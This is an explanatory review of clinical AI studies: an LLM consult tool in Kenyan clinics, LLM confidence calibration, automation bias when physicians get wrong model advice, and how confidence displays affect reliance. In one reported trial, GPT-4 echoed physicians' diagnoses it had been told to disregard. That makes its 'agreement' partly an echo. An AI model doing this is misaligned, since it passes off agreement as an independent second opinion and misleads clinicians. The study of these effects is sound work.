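The randomized trial, which was designed to measure patient outcomes, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025 and used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

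Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The results make an effect that large unlikely but don't rule out a small one. The control clinicians may also have performed unusually well. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some of them had probably used AI Consult until that week and kept what they had learned.

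The trial did find better records: in a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the trial found no difference in antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

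### Did clinicians write for the alert?

During the 2025 rollout, the share of visits rated red on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The clinicians may also have learned which notes the model rates green.

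The typical note grew from about 500 to 600 characters with the tool, and from about 400 to 490 without it. Clinicians can resolve some alerts by adding to the note. In one published example, the model gave a yellow alert because the notes on a ten-month-old with loose stools didn't mention how often they occurred, and the clinician added the frequency. That helps the child if the clinician asked the mother, but a clinician in a hurry could type a plausible answer without asking, and the record would look the same. Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate gave them a reason to do this, which makes the rate open to threshold gaming.

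Some of the evidence suggests real changes in care. First-check reds for treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. These reds are harder to clear with words alone, because clinicians usually clear them by changing a prescription. The physicians who graded the visits also found fewer wrong medications in the AI group.

Other evidence suggests that the notes changed in ways that language models score highly. The tool's apparent benefit was larger when GPT-4.1 and o3, two other OpenAI models, marked the visits instead of physicians. The reduction in history-taking errors rose from 32% to 46%, and the reduction in treatment errors from 13% to between 19 and 22%. Korom and colleagues raise Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. One clinician complained in the study's survey that the tool rated injections red even after they noted that the patient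 was vomiting everything, so at least some clinicians expected their notes to improve the tool's rating.

In the trial, notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. The improvement may have been partly in documentation rather than care, or care may have improved too little for the trial to detect the effect. Comparing the notes with recordings of the visits could distinguish these explanations, but neither study did this.

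### What a clinical model's own confidence is worth

A tool could hand cases to a senior clinician when its confidence is low, rather than when the danger is high. This would work only if its confidence differed between right and wrong answers. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested whether it did for 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They took 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and had GPT-4 reword each twice, for a total of 1,965 questions. Each model chose an answer and divided 100% of its confidence among the four options.

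| Model | Share of answers correct | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps in confidence between right and wrong answers, at only about 5 points. Its scores varied by about 15 points from question to question, so if they followed a bell curve, a right answer would outscore a wrong one only about 60% of the time. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. The weaker models tended to be more confident, so a clinic that chose between models by their stated confidence would tend to pick a worse one. The best models were not overconfident on average, and GPT-4o was right more often than its scores implied, but their scores carried little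 information about which answers to doubt.

Clinicians often need to know the chance that a patient has a disease before the test results come back, known as the pre-test probability. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, on estimating this probability for sepsis, irregular heartbeat and heart failure in 660 hospital patients. The researchers described each patient's vital signs and laboratory results in a sentence and asked the model whether the patient had the disease, with A for yes and B for no. They used the probability of the token "A" as the estimate. In a separate test, they asked the model to state a percentage.

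Neither estimate separated sick patients from healthy ones, with an average AUROC of 50% for token probability and 51% for the stated percentage. The token probabilities all lay between 32% and 34%, whatever the patient's condition. The calculation of a token probability does not depend on how many patients with such results turn out to have sepsis.

For sepsis, the nearly constant score looked well calibrated because 33% was close to the share of patients who had the disease. Its calibration error was 7 points, compared with 9 for a conventional classifier trained on the same measurements. For heart failure, which 11% of the patients had, the error was 21 to 25 points. The models' internal activity still contained useful information. A classifier that Gao and colleagues trained on Mistral's internal activity reached an AUROC of 71% for sepsis, close to that of the conventional classifier.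 But this method requires data from patients with known diagnoses, and a hospital that has such data can train the conventional classifier instead.

A much newer model did better at ranking patients, but its confidence was no more useful. In May 2026, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Thinking the records of past patients at a Turkish hospital who had suffered a brain haemorrhage (*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*). The model had to predict whether part of the brain would later lose its blood supply, a dangerous complication that affected 60 of the 201 patients in the main analysis. It made a prediction from the day 1 data and again after days 3 and 5, as did two intensive care specialists.

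The model gave fewer false reassurances than the specialists, meaning ratings of "low risk" for patients who went on to have the complication. Of the 60 patients who had it, the model falsely reassured 7 (12%) on day 1 and 2 (3%) by day 5, while each specialist falsely reassured between 7 and 14 (12 to 23%). The model was about as good as the specialists at telling who would have the complication, with AUROCs of 70 to 75% against 71 to 76%. It gave fewer false reassurances because it rated fewer patients low risk overall. Of the 141 patients who never had the complication, it rated about 43 (31%) low risk, compared with about 75 (53%) for the specialists, which left about 32 more patients under unnecessary watch.

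That trade-off may be worth making for a complication that can kill. But the specialists could have made much the same trade-off by calling fewer patients low risk, so a hospital doesn't need a model to miss fewer cases.

Ay and colleagues also asked the model how confident it was in each estimate. Its confidence averaged 74 to 75% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong. Predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong less often than the rest, but about a quarter of them were still wrong. When the researchers repeated the questions in new chats, the risk estimates barely changed, but the confidence varied considerably more. If a hospital used the model's stated confidence to decide which cases to hand to a specialist, it might refer a patient after one chat but not after another.

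Another approach is to train a model to recognize when a patient's record doesn't support a firm diagnosis. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained open models with 70 billion parameters on about 17,000 hospital notes and the official criteria for each disease. Before this training, the best model scored 6% on recognizing uncertain cases; afterwards, the models scored 59 to 66%. On published case reports, the trained models scored 80 to 90%, while GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 52%. On notes from another health system, the trained models averaged only 50%. This kind of flag can show a clinician which evidence is missing, so it is easier to act on than a percentage, but it would not catch a model that misreads a complete record.

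## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

Some of the red alerts in the Kenyan trial gave unsafe or inappropriate advice, and they looked the same on screen as the rest. To test how physicians respond to bad advice that carries no warning, Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan planted errors in a language model's recommendations. The errors lowered the physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by about 14 percentage points (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

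### The trial in Pakistan

The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. For 22 physicians, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The other 22 had access to the unaltered recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model.

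Akhtar and colleagues describe the scoring in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one, then chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Most of the marks were for the list of diagnoses and the evidence, so a physician who repeated a false argument could lose marks and still get the final diagnosis right. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which participants had received the errors.

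| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but the model's advice contained errors in only three. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the 14-point difference overall implies a difference of about 28 points on the cases with errors. That difference was probably larger still among physicians who consulted the model, since those who didn't read its advice couldn't have been misled by it.

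The drop should be smaller in a clinic, because a model in normal use would not make a serious error in half of cases. But rare errors may be harder to catch, since a physician who has just found one mistake is likely to look harder for the next. The trial also can't show whether the course helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

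### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

False information might mislead physicians whatever its source, so the drop in scores does not by itself prove automation bias.

To separate the two explanations, a trial would need another group that received the same false recommendations from a human source, such as a senior colleague. If physicians did worse with the advice labelled as AI, they would be trusting the machine more than a person. If they did equally badly with both, the false content would be enough to explain the drop. Sánchez cites an experiment of this kind, in which wrong advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. That result favours ordinary misinformation as the explanation.

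The control group received good recommendations, which may have raised its scores, so part of the 14-point difference could come from help that the other physicians didn't get. Comparing the physicians given wrong advice with a group given no advice would show whether the wrong advice made them do worse than they would have alone. Rodman and Zwaan make a related argument in a 2026 essay, summarized in *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, that the useful test is whether a physician with a model reasons better than a physician alone.

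The best remedy depends on what caused the drop. A general warning about machines might help if physicians believe an answer because a machine produced it, but it is of little use if any plausible falsehood misleads them. In that case, they would need to know which recommendation to doubt. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, an accuracy rating beside each recommendation raised scores.

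An older experiment, which involved no language model, found much larger effects. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps, too, combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

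A small study with real software comes closer to measuring whether people check less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the experiment, which Yan Chen and colleagues published in July 2026. Ten mammogram readers judged 60 cases without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the typical reader caught 71% of the cancers without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also examined these images slightly less when using the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The tool gave them no false argument to believe, so the ordinary effect of misinformation explains this result less well. But the change in gaze was tiny and may not account for so many missed cancers.

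### When the advice is usually right

Following a model's advice can help if the advice is usually good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted their answers and the case into the system, and then decided whether to revise their answers. The system could also produce a table showing where the physician and the model agreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

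Physicians scored 85% when the model answered first. Those who answered before the model scored 75% on their own and 82% after the model gave its answer. The model alone averaged 87%. Some of the second group's 7-point gain may have come from reconsidering the case, because no group took a second look without the model.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had used the same cases and scoring to test ordinary access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to their custom workflow. Their physicians were also more used to such tools, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

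The gains in the American trial are compatible with the losses in Pakistan because Everett and colleagues measured the net effect of mostly good advice, while Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of advice that someone had made worse. Even the mostly good advice did some harm. After physicians in the American trial's second group saw the model's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%.

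The physicians' answers also influenced the model, although it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases where the physician had answered first, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 14 times. In 29 matching cases where the model went first, this happened once. Nearly all the participants said that the model's recommendations made them more confident in their own list, but when the model had already read that list, its agreement was partly a result of having read it.

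### Looking for copied advice in real notes

Evidence from live consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. A chatbot built on a small OpenAI model interviewed two-thirds of the patients before their appointments. It then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read for about 15 seconds. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it.

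To look for signs of copying, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the specialists' notes on chatbot patients (576 notes) from their notes on other patients (300 notes). The classifier did no better than chance, which Tao and colleagues call compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt what the chatbot had written.

This finding is limited. The researchers had shown the report only on the patient's phone, to prevent specialists from pasting it into their notes. If a specialist accepted a wrong diagnosis and typed it in a few words, the note would look like any other, and the classifier could detect only a general change across many notes. The comparison also did not separate out the cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that would reveal overreliance.

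In a separate check, the report and the specialist's note agreed on the diagnosis in 67% of chatbot cases and disagreed in no more than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. So when the specialist recorded a diagnosis, the two agreed more than 90% of the time. The chatbot may have been right, or the specialists may have gone along with it. More than half of the specialists (63 of 111) found the tool useful for decisions and named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature.

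### Fluent explanations

A language model can also make another system's error more convincing. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Image-recognition software made a prediction for every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that exactly 10 of the 12 predictions were right.

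Some participants saw only the prediction and the software's confidence. Others saw a heat map of the regions that mattered most, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret pictures. GPT-4V explained the software's prediction whether it was right or wrong. In one case the software mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the two halves of the mole did not match, a textbook warning sign.

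| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the software was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations made people more likely to follow the software whether it was right or wrong. They still produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points, because the software was right five times out of six. If both effects stayed the same size, the gain would disappear once the software's accuracy fell below about 61% (21.1 ÷ 34.5). The average also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed melanoma is usually worse for the patient.

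The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation they saw. In an article for Columbia DBMI, his university department, Xu attributes this to expertise, which lets physicians check an explanation against what they already know. But without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for Xu's view, because more of the students than of the physicians were right only when the software was right.

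With the software's help, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in about a third of cases. The software itself was right in nearly four out of five, so the physicians also rejected much of its correct advice. In an article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that they did best with the prediction alone. Their gain was 8 points smaller with the language model's explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

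Some participants saw the software's prediction before making their own judgment and others saw it afterwards. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were right only when the software was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw its prediction first. That measure is flawed because it also counts physicians who simply couldn't diagnose the images that the software got wrong.

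### Designs that depend on a human check

Many systems send low-confidence outputs to a person on the assumption that the person will find the mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always find them, and lawyers who file invented citations without checking them also fail to catch mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, missed errors more than doubled the total cost. An organisation can estimate its own miss rate by planting known errors among the cases for review, as Qazi and colleagues did. It should plant errors in far fewer than half of the cases, or reviewers will notice and become unusually careful.

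The model's suggestions are least reliable in the cases it defers to a reviewer, because a score that discriminates well puts most of the wrong answers below the cut-off. Whether reviewers should see these suggestions depends on how often they are right. Based on the lay people's results for written explanations, showing suggestions that were right in 75% of deferred cases would raise accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but accuracy would fall by about 4 points if only half were right. The break-even point will be different for registry staff and physicians, and an organisation can find it by having some reviewers work without the suggestions.

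Reviewers can also answer before they see the model's output. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this order took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance, and the final scores were no better. Answering first should help most when the model is wrong, and the model in that trial was usually right. For the model's agreement to count as a second opinion, the model should also answer before it sees the reviewer's answer.

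Confident errors are harder to catch because a system that defers only low-confidence cases never sends them to a person. Even when a person reads every case, flags on the doubtful ones may lead them to assume that the rest are safe. The mammography tool marked suspicious regions rather than low confidence, but unmarked regions seem to have reassured readers in the same way, since they missed cancers that they had found without the tool. A hospital that flags doubtful outputs therefore also needs reviewers who don't know the model's conclusions to check a random sample of the unflagged cases.

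## Showing a confidence score to the person who decides

The wrong recommendations in the Pakistani trial looked just like the right ones. A confidence score beside each answer could help the reader decide which ones to check. In experiments, such scores usually change how much people follow the advice, but they improve decisions much less reliably.

Measuring three outcomes helps show the difference. Agreement is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the model's. Accuracy is the share in which the person's final answer is right. Accuracy when the model is wrong is the share of the model's errors in which the person's final answer is still right.

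Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a person follows it on 70 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20. Agreement is 80%, the person's accuracy is also 80%, and the person's accuracy when the model is wrong is 50%. With a new display, the person follows the model on five more of its right answers and five more of its wrong ones. Agreement rises to 90% and the person's accuracy stays at 80%, but their accuracy when the model is wrong falls to 25%. A developer who measured only agreement might wrongly conclude that the display improved the person's decisions.

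### Three ways to score the same answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three kinds of score in an experiment with 192 people in the United States. Most had a university degree and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of written answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which got four of them wrong. Everyone read the same answers and could follow the links in them or search the web. One group of 48 saw no score, and each of the other three groups saw a different kind.

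For the whole-answer score, the researchers asked the model to give a number from 0 to 100% with its answer. The screen showed the uncertainty as a bar, and the red section was longer when the answer was less certain.

For the step-level scores, the model divided its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and gave each one a confidence score. The researchers then adjusted the scores with a published method. Participants saw a diagram of linked boxes, each with a score.

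The researchers calculated each word's uncertainty score from its token probabilities. For words with several tokens, they averaged the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, converted the result back to a probability and subtracted it from 1. More uncertain words had a darker red background. Participants could set a cut-off so that only the most uncertain words stayed red.

This averaging can hide real doubt. Suppose a drug's name consists of four tokens. The model gives the first one a probability of 50%, because another drug is about as likely, and each of the rest 99%, because they only complete the name. The word's uncertainty then comes out at 17%, although the model was almost evenly split between two drugs. Shading can also mark a harmless choice between synonyms.

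The three displays differ in more than their level of detail. Two use verbalized confidence and one uses token probability, and a bar, a diagram and red shading may each affect readers differently. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. The experiment fairly compares three realistic designs, but it can't show that detail alone caused the differences in the results.

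| What people saw | Agreement | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 67.4% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 52.8% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 76.8% | 43.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 81.6% | 49.4% |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 88.1% | 41.7% |

(The first two columns are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't exactly match the averages of the last two.)

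Word shading was the only display that clearly changed how often people followed the model. They followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, with no clear difference between the two effects. Since half the answers were wrong, the extra agreement did not improve accuracy. None of the differences in overall accuracy was larger than chance could explain.

Red warnings made people more trusting. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level scores reassure readers about particular parts of a text, perhaps because a few red words make the rest look safe. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it visual noise.

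With step-level scores, by contrast, people had an estimated 32% chance of clicking a link in the answer, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and a 25% chance of searching the web, compared with 34%. Agreement hardly changed. People seem to have studied the diagram instead of looking things up, although it contained only the model's assessment of its own argument.

Checking less did no measurable harm here, but checking did not help much anyway. The group without scores looked things up more often and still answered only 53% of the questions correctly when the model was wrong, about the same as chance. A display that discourages searching could do more harm on questions that a short search can settle.

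The whole-answer and step-level scores also made people less sure of their own answers. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 4.25 without a score, 4.09 with the whole-answer score and 3.96 with the step-level scores. Lower confidence did not help these participants find the errors, though it might be useful for overconfident people.

The scores may have been uninformative. The researchers deliberately left them uncalibrated to match what current products could display, and chose a set of questions balanced between right and wrong answers and between high and low uncertainty. If high scores were as common on wrong answers as on right ones, participants could not have used them to tell which answers were right. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to uncalibrated scores than of how much an informative score could help.

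### When the score tracks the errors

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) controlled how well the confidence labels matched the quality of the advice. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and let them answer alone before showing them advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven, it was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one, and on the other five it was medium.

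After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with suitable labels but by only 2 points on those with misleading ones. People who had started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they changed it when right advice was labelled low-confidence, and accuracy fell when wrong advice was labelled high-confidence. Fregosi and colleagues describe the suitable labels as well calibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination, because the labels gave right advice either higher or lower confidence than wrong advice.

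No group received the advice without labels, so the 20 points include the benefit of the advice itself. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles could account for some of the difference. Still, the contrast suggests that people respond to a score that separates correct advice from incorrect advice, and that they respond just as readily to one that doesn't.

Real models rarely produce such a clean signal. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared ideal warnings with warnings based on a model's own uncertainty. They used recordings of a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 tries to pick it out from many similar ones. The 210 participants took the place of the person giving the description. Most had to decide whether to accept the model's move without seeing which piece it had chosen.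 Only about 36% of the moves were right.

| What came with the move | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with warnings on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with warnings based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A description of the chosen piece helped a lot, even without a confidence score, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Ideal warnings, which the researchers placed on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, helped further.

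For the realistic warnings, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a warning when the probabilities were spread widely enough across the pieces. Of the moves with a warning, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so warnings placed at random would have been nearly as accurate.

People trusted these warnings anyway. When a right move carried a warning, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Counting both accepting a right move and refusing a wrong one as correct, people decided correctly about 56% of the time with the description alone, 67% with the ideal warnings and 54% with the realistic ones. The drop from 56% to 54% may be chance, but there is no sign that the model's own warnings improved decisions.

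### Pharmacists checking pills

Professionals may use a score better than members of the public, because they can check the advice against their own knowledge. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized trial with 30 US pharmacists, reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. An image classifier, not a language model, identified the pills in a photograph of a filled bottle, and the pharmacist had to accept the bottle or reject it as the wrong medicine.

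Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with the software's advice. Fifteen of the pharmacists saw marks showing whether the pills matched in colour, shape, imprint and scoring. The other 15 also saw a chart of the software's uncertainty. The researchers made the chart by running the classifier 50 times on each image with random parts of the network switched off, and plotting the resulting probabilities. A wide spread in the probabilities indicated high uncertainty.

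| Situation | Bottles per pharmacist | Correct decisions, plain advice | Correct decisions, advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rightly approves | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Software rightly rejects | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Software wrongly rejects | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Software wrongly approves | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The uncertainty chart made pharmacists more independent of the software. These figures imply that they agreed with it about 80% of the time with the chart and 83% without, while their accuracy when the software was wrong was 86% with the chart and 81% without. But overall accuracy was slightly lower with the chart, because pharmacists rejected more correctly filled bottles that the software had approved.

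Lester and colleagues argue that the display is worth having because it protects patients from the wrong medicine. The evidence is very thin for the most dangerous situation, when the software approves a wrong bottle. Each group had 15 pharmacists who each checked two such bottles, which gives only 30 decisions per group. The difference between 76.7% and 83.3% correct is therefore only two decisions, 23 versus 25.

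The estimate of extra rejections is based on far more data. Pharmacists would reject 8 of every 1,000 correct bottles that the software approved when given plain advice, and 59 when shown the uncertainty chart. An average US community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so at these rates the chart would cause about 60 more needless second looks each week. The real number would probably be lower, because the researchers had selected difficult images to bring the software's accuracy down from 98% to 79%, which gave the pharmacists good reason to be suspicious.

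By the cost rule, taking a second look 60 times could be worthwhile if it prevents one serious mistake, but the trial is too small to show how many mistakes the chart would prevent. Pharmacists with the chart also decided faster than those with plain advice, but they were about seven years younger on average, so the chart may not be the reason.

There is little other evidence from clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI advice in medicine, and only two had tested the effect of showing the system's certainty. In one, certainty scores improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the system reported high certainty. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians.

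Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, and only three used language models. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so some smaller experiments on certainty displays may be missing. Of the 18 studies that recorded clinicians' actions, most measured agreement with the system or changes of mind, and only two reported how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. The review therefore gives hospitals little evidence about whether a display would help their staff catch errors.

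Even accuracy may be too narrow a measure. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a position paper from Carnegie Mellon University, that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a system is useful to clinicians. For example, a confidence score might help a patient by prompting the doctor to order another test, even if the first diagnosis doesn't change.

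### The record on similar cases

A confidence score describes the model's estimate for one case, but a system can instead report how often it has been right on similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a study in which 272 people judged from a short profile whether someone in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Most of them had help from a random forest, a conventional classifier that was right on 80% of cases.

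To produce the record, the researchers trained a simpler second model, a decision tree, to predict where the classifier would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups by characteristics such as age and education. For each profile, the screen showed the classifier's accuracy for similar people, for example 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%. The ordinary confidence score was the average probability across the many decision trees that made up the classifier.

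Each participant judged 40 profiles, and the classifier was wrong on eight. The researchers chose these errors so that four had a low confidence score and a poor record on similar cases, and four had a high score and a good record. The last three columns of the table compare the odds that a person followed the classifier with the odds when people saw only its prediction. For example, doubling the odds would raise agreement from 75% to about 86%.

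| What people saw | Accuracy | Odds of following: classifier right | Odds of following: wrong, low score | Odds of following: wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and "80% accurate overall" | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and record on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

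People without help scored 78%. Knowing the classifier's overall accuracy did not clearly improve on that, which makes sense because the same figure appeared beside every prediction, so people could not use it to tell which ones to doubt. Seeing the record on similar cases improved accuracy, and seeing the ordinary confidence score helped about as much.

With either display, people rejected more of the classifier's low-score errors but accepted more of its high-score ones. These effects roughly cancelled out across all eight errors, so people's accuracy when the classifier was wrong did not clearly change. The improvement came from the 32 cases where the classifier was right, because people followed it more often in those cases.

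*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026), a later paper for clinicians based on the same data, describes the record more favorably, as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. But in the original results, people who saw the record had nearly twice the odds of following such an error as people who saw only the prediction. They followed these errors somewhat less than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance. The participants were members of the public judging incomes, so the study is weak evidence about physicians.

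The record has a practical advantage over a bare score, because a user can ask where the number came from and an organisation can recompute it from its own cases. The record should use cases the model was not trained on. The random forest was 90% accurate on its training data but 80% on new people, so a record based on the training data would have overstated its accuracy. For a language model that answers open questions, someone must also mark past answers and decide which questions count as similar.

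A simpler approach is to tell people in words where the system tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports mixed results from several image and text tasks. People were worse at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart when they saw only the AI's prediction than when they worked alone, but adding a description of the AI's weakness removed that harm. The descriptions did not change overall accuracy on satellite images. Where they did help, it was partly because people relied more on the AI in the cases the descriptions did not mention.

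### Is the person better on those cases?

People who see a low score are meant to rely on their own judgment. This improves accuracy only if their judgment is better than the model's on those cases. Researchers call this complementarity, where the person and the model make different mistakes and so can do better together than either could alone.

Suppose a model gives 80 of 100 cases a confidence score of 90% and gets 72 of them right. It gives the other 20 a score of 40% and gets 8 right. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the model is right on 80 cases in all. A person follows the model on the 80 high-score cases and decides the other 20 alone.

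| The person's accuracy on the 20 low-score cases | Right answers among those 20 | Right answers among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 84 |
| 40% | 8 | 80 |
| 25% | 5 | 77 |

The change in accuracy equals the share of cases the person takes over, multiplied by the difference between the person's accuracy and the model's on those cases. For the person in the top row, that is 20% × (60% − 40%), or 4 points. The person's overall accuracy isn't part of the calculation. Someone who would get 65 of the 100 cases right alone can raise the total to 84. An expert who would get 78 right alone adds nothing if they are only as accurate as the model on the 20 cases they take over.

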